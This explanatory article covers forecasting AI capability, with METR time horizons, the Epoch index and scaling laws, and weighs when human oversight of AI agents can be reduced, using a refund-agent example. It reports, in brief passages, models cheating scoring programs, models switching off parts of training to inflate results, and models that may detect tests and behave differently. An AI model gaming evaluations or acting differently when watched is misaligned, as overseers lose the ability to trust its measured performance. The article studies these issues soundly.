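# Forecasting how fast AI will improve and deciding when human oversight can be reduced

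## How fast AI will improve and how closely to watch it

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI models will be able to do at some later date. Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. Many organisations' plans to hand real work to AI depend on models soon becoming good enough to need less oversight. That expectation combines a forecast about technology with a judgement about when people can stop checking, and the judgement can be wrong even if the forecast is right.

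Much of the confusion comes from using "good" to mean both capable and reliable. Capability is what a model can do when it succeeds, and researchers usually measure it by average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the model succeeds, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A model that solves 95 problems in 100 is very capable, but whether people can leave it unsupervised depends on how much harm the five failures cause and whether anyone could have predicted them.

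### Models, agents and the sources of improvement

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous number of examples and uses them to produce text, images, code or other material. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes how these models work. Data passes through layers of simple processing units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the "weights") when the model makes mistakes. Engineers do not write the rules by hand, and researchers still understand poorly how the finished network works, so people learn what a model will do mostly by trying it.

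An agent is a model that takes many steps with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to finish a task. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval as a suitable job for an agent because it involves exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly. At an online shop, such an agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, check the returns policy, decide whether to give a refund, send the money and write the reply. If it misreads the policy, it can send money the shop doesn't owe, whereas a chatbot would only give the customer a wrong answer.

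Developers have four main ways to improve a system like this. The first is larger training runs. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Computing power for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues in the safety report, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Technical scores have risen with computing power along fairly predictable curves, known as scaling laws. Usefulness does not always follow the same curve. For example, OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though its technical gains matched the scaling laws.

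After pre-training, the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. Automatic verification suits mathematics and code better than refund requests, where a computer can't check against an answer key whether to believe a customer who says a kettle is broken. Experts disagree about how far gains on checkable problems carry over to other work.

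Developers can also let a model use more computation when it answers. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps and compares alternatives before it replies, which raises scores on hard problems. The same model can give a better answer to a customer willing to pay and wait for it.

The last source is better surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding. It gives the model memory, a browser, access to databases, and a loop in which to plan and act. For the shop, a link to the courier's tracking records might prevent more wrong refunds than a new model would. A forecast based only on training runs will leave out these gains.

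Together these methods had made models much more capable by the second half of 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a July statement from researchers, companies and government institutes, reports that new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Forecasters now delegate work to AI too. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checking ten predictions about that year's AI had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the scoring.

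### Forms of oversight

The strictest arrangement is review before action, in which a person approves each output or step before it takes effect. In the shop, the agent drafts every refund and a clerk compares the claim with the order before releasing the money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common label "in the loop" for this and rates it the strongest and slowest form, but says it tends to decay into rubber-stamping when volume is high. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. A clerk who approves "refund the kettle and apologise" would not see that the agent then entered $300 instead of $30.

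The shop can relax this when the stakes are low. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, summarises a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries the user sets. Under a similar rule, the agent might pay refunds below $50 itself and queue the rest for the clerk.

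With sampling, a supervisor reviews some of the agent's decisions after they take effect. For example, the agent pays every refund, and on Friday a supervisor reads fifty of the week's thousand cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes this kind of periodic review as asynchronous oversight; in that study, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. A supervisor can use a sample to estimate how often the agent errs, but any wrong refunds in it have already been paid. Small samples also often miss rare errors. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, a random fifty will contain no wrong refunds about 60% of the time.

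Review by exception goes further by letting the system act by itself, with people stepping in on alarms, samples or requests for help. The shop's software might raise an alarm when one customer claims a fifth refund in a month, and the agent might pass a case to the clerk when the customer's photograph contradicts the courier's record. This "on the loop" form keeps most of the speed, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it relies on human vigilance, which fades, and on a signal that can distinguish bad actions from unusual ones. A rush of refunds after a faulty batch of kettles is unusual but correct, while a steady trickle to a fraudster who has worked out which stories succeed looks like ordinary business. A manager "over the loop" is further removed, setting the refund policy and reading monthly totals. This arrangement copes with any volume but reveals harm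 to an individual customer late.

Moving from approving every action to reviewing exceptions changes the person's role as well as their workload. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* adopts Baum and Laux's account, in which a person in the loop helps produce the output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can only correct it. If the clerk goes home sick, refunds that need prior approval stop and customers complain, whereas under review by exception refunds continue with nobody watching them.

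Some users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, which is more consistent with a change in how users supervise the agent than with simple neglect. Part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing a default setting that requires manual approval. Programmers can also usually undo a bad edit, so the findings may not apply to clerks who send money.

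### The argument for cutting supervision

The case for planning on less supervision has four premises:

1. Models will improve quickly.
2. Improvement lowers the error rate on the task in hand.
3. The errors that remain are tolerable.
4. Where the remaining errors are tolerable, people can cut supervision.

If all four hold for the refund agent, the shop can plan to move its clerks to other work. If any one fails, the shop may still be able to cut supervision, but it needs another reason.

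People who expect rapid gains point to a long run of steady growth in the inputs to AI and to the resulting gains in ability. The length of software task that agents can complete, measured in human working time, doubled about every seven months over six years. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close, with one large underestimate. AI may also speed up AI research. On this view, approval steps that made sense for last year's model waste the abilities of this year's. Data from Anthropic lend some support to this view. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. However, Anthropic sells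 the agent and its staff are unusually skilled users, so the result is weak evidence of how much autonomy an agent could handle in a setting such as a shop's refund desk.

Others expect problems to persist despite the gains. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, calls capabilities "jagged" because systems that excel at hard problems fail at some simple ones. It adds that test results often overstate practical value, and that existing techniques reduced failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Specific examples of failure go out of date quickly, but a more lasting concern is that average success can rise while the remaining failures stay hard to predict. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton University team that studies how to evaluate agents, gives a different reason for caution in AI as Normal Technology's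 *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He accepts that capabilities are advancing very rapidly, but argues that organisations take decades to rearrange work around a new technology. Factory owners who only replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little, and the layouts that exploited electricity took 40 years to develop.

The two camps therefore disagree less than one might expect about how fast AI will improve, though the question remains open. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, set out four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judged all four plausible. If progress stalls, people still supply detailed prompts and review the work. If it continues at the recent pace, AI systems complete month-long professional tasks in digital environments but typically rely on people for high-level direction. Even a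 fairly optimistic forecast thus leaves people a supervisory role, while removing much of the routine prompting and checking.

The sharper dispute is over whether general improvement in AI lowers the error rate on a specific task. Those who expect problems to persist argue that a higher score in mathematics is little evidence that a model will make fewer mistakes with the shop's refunds. Those who expect rapid gains reply that broad improvement has usually reached practical tasks eventually, and that the shop can measure its own error rate to check.

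Even people who expect very fast progress disagree about whether the remaining errors are tolerable. Some worry most about misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore Consensus that behaviour which undermines human control has become a major obstacle to safety testing. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, a low measured error rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone with this concern can accept the most aggressive forecast of capability and want more supervision as a result.

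A tolerable error rate is enough to justify less supervision only if the sole purpose of supervision is to catch errors. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives other purposes: supplying human authority, exercising judgement about context, and clarifying what the user wanted. Even if an agent never misapplies a shop's refund policy, a person still has to decide whether to be generous to a bereaved customer whose case the policy does not cover, and take responsibility for that decision.

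### The need for oversight and the ability to provide it

All four premises concern the need for oversight, meaning how much harm would follow if nobody checked. They do not address the ability to provide it, meaning whether the people assigned to check can see a problem, understand it and stop it in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They describe users who approve request after request until they stop paying close attention, and argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that checking requires.

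As an AI agent improves, each task needs less human review, but the reviewer may also become less likely to catch an error. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 refunds a day and the agent gets one in twenty wrong. The clerk sees ten errors a day and has good reason to look closely. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, the clerk sees one error in a five-day week, among 999 correct refunds, and may well approve it. The shop may also give the better agent larger jobs, such as disputes with suppliers, which would raise the need for review again.

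If the clerk no longer catches errors and the errors still matter, the shop still needs protection. It can cap the size of refunds, hold payments for a day so that mistakes can be reversed, or keep the agent off that work. It can also ask the clerk for fewer approvals. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that overly frequent or rushed requests lower the quality of review, so a clerk who sees only the twenty doubtful cases may do better than one who sees all two hundred.

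Official and company guidance already allows for less supervision once people have observed an agent performing reliably. Bengio and colleagues say in the Singapore Consensus that operators can relax approval requirements once agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". OpenAI likewise advises human oversight of large refunds until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. A plan that counts on next year's model doesn't meet this condition, because nobody has observed that model's performance yet. Organisations cannot avoid such plans altogether, because they hire staff and sign contracts months ahead, but they can wait for the evidence before deciding to remove a safeguard.

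The first step in testing the argument is to forecast progress by choosing a measure, extending its trend while allowing for a change of pace, and checking how accurate earlier forecasts were. The next step is to compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, with results in real work, and to convert the capability forecast into an error rate for a particular task. Rare disasters and misaligned behaviour need a separate allowance because an average error rate is a poor guide to them. The human supervisors need testing as well as the model. A manager can then use the results to decide whether a task still needs review, reduce supervision in stages, and restore it if the errors return.

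## Choosing a measure of progress

A forecast of AI progress predicts the future value of some number, so it only helps with decisions that depend on that number. In 2024, someone could have correctly predicted that the best models would stay near 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law, and still have missed nearly all of their improvement on long software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that the length of software task OpenAI's models could complete half the time rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to roughly 3 hours for GPT-5, released in 2025.

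### Single benchmark scores

The simplest measure is the percentage of questions a model gets right on one benchmark. It is easy to collect, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the test, but it quickly becomes less useful as models improve. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Two years later GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2%. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that models solve nearly all the tasks and their scores no longer distinguish the strong models from one another.

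The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, co-wrote one called Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score was 13.4% at its release in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. The new exam leaves some room to measure further progress, but a forecaster can't draw one trend through its scores and MMLU's, because the percentages aren't on a common scale. Scoring 13.4% on the new exam is clearly harder than scoring 43.9% on MMLU, but the percentages don't show how much harder.

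Percentages also make differences near 100% look small. In a July comparison of metrics, METR (2026) points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. One alternative is to count "nines", so that 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

A score also depends on how much computation the tester lets the model use, so a forecast needs to specify that amount. The same comparison cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

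### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score so that researchers can compare models from different years. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, by the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

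The method gives each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how steeply scores on it rise as models become more capable. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The analyst fits all these numbers together to match the observed scores as closely as possible. Models that have taken two benchmarks link them on a common scale. In early 2025, for example, leading models scored around 90% on MMLU and no more than 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the exam would get a much higher difficulty number than MMLU. The analyst can then compare an old model that took only MMLU with a new one that took only the exam.

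The drawback is that points on the index do not correspond to any number of hours, dollars or avoided mistakes. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, as on a temperature scale, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as a model at 80. Analysts can still use points to rank models and compare gaps. If the statistical model is right, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe a trade-off in which Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside measure, but the result is harder to interpret.

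The index is therefore better for questions about pace than about readiness. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On readiness, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

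### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because ordinary benchmarks couldn't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7.

METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks. The shortest, such as answering a question about a programming language, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a trading program by writing code for graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

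METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

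Next the AI agent attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Software and people look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and reviewers re-score those runs. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

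METR now has a success rate for each task and a length for each task, and fits a logistic curve to them. In the original version, the probability p that an agent completes a task of length t follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. On the right, α reflects how able the agent is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. The fit gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that no single family dominates.

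The last step is to read task lengths off the curve. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). For example, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 has a 65% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 35% chance at a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters a great deal when converting a horizon into an error rate.

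METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a person. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, and the method does not test how long it can safely work unattended.

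Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, two hundred two-minute refunds may fill most of a clerk's day, but an agent that handles them has shown only that it can do two-minute tasks. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

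The 50% success rate is also an average over uneven results. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager with a task from the first group would find the agent much better than its horizon suggests.

The person in the comparison is a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer in the first week of a contract. Someone who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover a full day of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They all have automatic scoring and involve no other agents, few of them limit resources in a way that matters, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's own list of these differences to argue that the results reveal very little about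 real work. That conclusion is too strong, since models that fail tidy tasks are unlikely to manage untidy ones. But a shop can't assume that its refund agent has the same horizon as a programming agent.

Equal ratios between horizons don't always mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

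### Saturation and corrections

METR's published horizons have moved even when the models have not. Version 1.1 enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 models. The new figures generally fell inside the old intervals, but the changes were large enough to matter to anyone drawing a trend:

| Model | Version 1.0 horizon in minutes (interval) | Version 1.1 horizon in minutes (interval) | Change |
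|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR cites this as an example of how results become more sensitive to the analyst's choices as the suite saturates.

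Saturation affects this measure differently from MMLU. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Once the model solves many of the hardest tasks, the tasks no longer set an upper limit on the estimate, and the interval widens. Lee gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

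In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The obvious solution, adding longer tasks, is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers would take a month off work to do it. METR has already had to economise on timings. In version 1.1, people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

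Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite looks exhausted only because a 50% success rate is such a low standard, and that it still has plenty of room to measure improvement at 80%. This is a good reason to forecast the 80% horizon, which is also closer to what a user needs. He adds that Mythos was not far off the existing trend on the Epoch index, so people who followed that index could reasonably have drawn different conclusions about the model from people who followed the time horizon.

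A model's measured time horizon also depends on how many tokens it can use. The UK's AI Security Institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens. METR quotes the institute's explanation that without the cap, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate." The cap makes it possible to compare models, but the resulting horizon understates what they could do with more tokens.

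The human timings are another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in those timings included. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's data are better evidence about the rate of growth than about any one model's horizon.

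Developers could also raise their models' scores without making the models more useful. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topic of every task is public, so a company could train on similar material and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to.

### METR's newer measures

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged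 none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to research than coding exercises are, but their scores are harder to reproduce because they depend on the opinions of a few judges.

In July METR had proposed a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon. METR (2026) defines it as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. The measure depends on a pattern in earlier tests, in which agents made quick gains and then stalled while people kept making progress.

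METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that has gained 1% by the time it has spent $2,500 has matched a person, so its expenditure horizon is $2,500. METR ran six agents from an already well-optimised starting point, spending more than $10,000, and estimated horizons between zero and about $3,000.

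The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The models also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. All the models tested are now old, so the figures don't describe current frontier models.

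Unlike a time horizon, this measure records the size of an improvement rather than a pass or fail, and it includes the cost of experiments. But it applies only to problems with a clear numerical goal and fairly steady progress. METR acknowledges that the measure stops working once agents beat people at every budget, because the two curves no longer cross. It also covers only agents working alone, whereas most organisations want to know what a person can do with an agent's help.

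In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models on that task, but the pilot does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

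### An audit of the forecasting record

A forecaster might try to combine several imperfect measures. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from the public record up to August 2026 by relating the resources that go into models, especially training computation, to the models' capabilities. He catalogued 62 systems and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections. He found that the record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so he published an audit of the record instead.

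Costa needed both computation and time horizon figures to relate the two, but only 7 of the 62 systems had both. Developers had not disclosed training computation for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained weights anyone can download, had a computation figure, but none had a METR time horizon. It would have been wrong to fill the gaps by assuming that figures were missing at random, because disclosure depends on the company and the year.

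Revising a benchmark can also change how fast progress appears to be. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's suite. A straight-line fit between the logarithms of their old and new horizons had a slope of 1.21, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount. At 1.21, two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who combined old scores for earlier models with new scores for recent ones would mistake part of the change in the benchmark for faster progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

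His last problem was that the record relied on few sources. Of its 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's version 1.1. Those 52 aren't independent confirmations, because they share tasks, human timings and a fitting method, and a flaw in any of these would affect them all.

Costa chose his systems for this analysis, so the percentages describe only his sample. He doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. For instance, a trend of scores against release dates needs no computation figures, so it avoids the first problem, though not the other two. But his audit does show that a narrow statistical interval around a forecast date understates the full uncertainty, because it leaves out changes in the test and the chance that the forecast's main source is wrong.

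### A checklist for judging a measure

1. Headroom: the best current models should still fail many of the tasks, and the models expected by the forecast date should still fail some. For a time horizon, look for plenty of tasks well beyond the latest estimate, with lengths that people have actually timed.
2. Relevance: the tasks should resemble the work in question in subject, in the background knowledge they require and in the cost of a mistake. For the refund agent, a few hundred of the shop's own past cases would probably be more informative than any public score.
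3. Stable scoring: every point on the trend should use the same version of the test, the same kind of scaffolding and a comparable budget. If the test has changed, enough models should have taken both versions to show how the scores relate.
4. Resistance to cheating by the model: someone should read a sample of the successful runs, and gains should survive a fresh test. Private tasks help too, because developers can't train on them.

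## Extending a trend and allowing for a change of pace

The simplest forecast assumes that a measure will keep growing at its recent rate. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend them with the formula

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

H0 is the starting horizon, t is the time from the starting date to the forecast date, and D is the doubling time. After one doubling time the horizon is twice H0, and after two it is four times H0. The formula assumes that D stays constant, which is the part people dispute most.

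### A forecast for December 2027

Suppose a software company wants to estimate how long a task AI agents will be able to complete by December 2027. It starts from METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 22 months earlier. METR's data support two plausible doubling times. The trend since 2019 gives about seven months, which multiplies horizons by 3.3 a year. The trend since 2024 gives 131 days, which multiplies them by 6.9 a year.

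At seven months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.1 times and grows by a factor of 8.8, to tasks of about 106 hours, or nearly three 40-hour weeks. At 131 days per doubling, it doubles 5.1 times and grows by a factor of 35, to tasks of about 420 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks.

The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Starting from 5 hours at the slower pace gives 44 hours, and starting from 66 hours at the faster pace gives about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This range is wider than a 95% interval would be, because it pairs the extremes of both inputs.

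Most of the forecast's width comes from uncertainty in the starting value. The top of the starting value's interval is 13 times the bottom, while the faster pace gives a result four times the slower one. The results from the two paces move further apart every month, but they would take about three and a half years to differ by a factor of 13. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that 12 hours was close to the most that METR's tasks could measure, so for a forecast less than two years ahead, adding long tasks would help more than a better estimate of the doubling time.

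The doubling time also depends on which model the forecaster starts from. With two models, the calculation is D = t / log₂(H1/H0), where t is the time between their releases and H0 and H1 are the earlier and later horizons. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.6 is 4.7 months starting from GPT-4, 3.4 months from o1 and 3 months from GPT-5. GPT-5.2, released two months before Opus 4.6, had about half its horizon. Extending that two-month doubling to December 2027 gives a horizon of about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work. Fitting a line through many models avoids the most extreme estimates, but the analyst still has to choose the first model.

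The slower pace implied about 16 hours by May 2026, and the faster one about 19. METR's next estimate, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that month, is consistent with both.

### Why scaling laws do not date abilities

Scaling laws are much smoother than the horizon trend, but they best predict training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. To predict a larger model's loss, a developer trains several small models, plots their loss against the computation each one used, and extends the curve. The prediction is often close to the larger model's actual loss.

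But the curve plots loss against computation, not time, so the forecaster must still guess when a developer will pay for the larger run. Even if the forecaster knew that date, they couldn't tell from the loss which tasks the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over a very large number of small predictions, while a task may need a long series of steps to go right.

If a task has 50 steps and one wrong step ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.5% of its attempts correctly. At 95% per step it completes 8%, at 99% it completes 61%, and at 99.9% it completes 95%. The agent improves steadily at each step, but someone who records only completed tasks sees little progress for a long time and then a sudden rise. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which makes the numbers less extreme. Giving partial credit reveals the improvement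 earlier. For example, a shop testing its refund agent can record whether the agent found the right order, read the policy correctly and entered the right amount, as well as whether the whole refund was correct.

When scores are low, people also mistake exponential growth for linear growth. Suppose an agent's success rate on a set of jobs goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects two more points a year will conclude that 50% is 23 years away. If the rate is doubling each year, the agent will pass 50% in less than four years. The step from 2% to 4% looks small on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as the step from 10% to 20%.

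A success rate above 50% can't double, so log-odds, the scale METR uses for its curves, are a better guide over the full range. On that scale, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, but going from 50% to 52% is a gain of only 0.08. Two percentage points are therefore about nine times as much progress starting from 2% as starting from 50%. A score that has doubled once may still not double again. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the difference between two successes and four could easily be luck.

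### The faster trend since 2024

When METR introduced its time horizons in 2025, it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, though the evidence came from only a few models. Later models strengthened that evidence. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found that progress had sped up on three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three measures best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

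A jump raises every later value in a forecast by the same amount, while a steeper line adds more each year. Epoch AI couldn't determine the new rate precisely, because several other curves fitted the individual measures well. It also couldn't isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning at about the same time. The fourth measure, an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

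Some forecasters expected the faster pace to fade because it relied on rapid increases in spending on reinforcement learning, which would become much more expensive to continue. When reinforcement learning used 1% of a training budget, a developer could increase it tenfold and add 9% to the total cost. Once it uses half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. They expected models to keep the gains from 2024 and 2025, but the horizon to go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

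The expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2025, when Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) noted that the only change in METR's data was a steeper slope in recent years. Evidence from the first half of 2026 was harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that one apparent sign of acceleration on agentic tasks was a single data point and could have resulted from an unusually large increase in training computation, which developers might not be able to repeat.

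Anthropic's figures from that spring show how much an estimated speed-up can depend on one model. With the change of slope at Claude Opus 4.5, growth in the company's capabilities index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the change at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The larger increase depends heavily on the high score of Mythos Preview.

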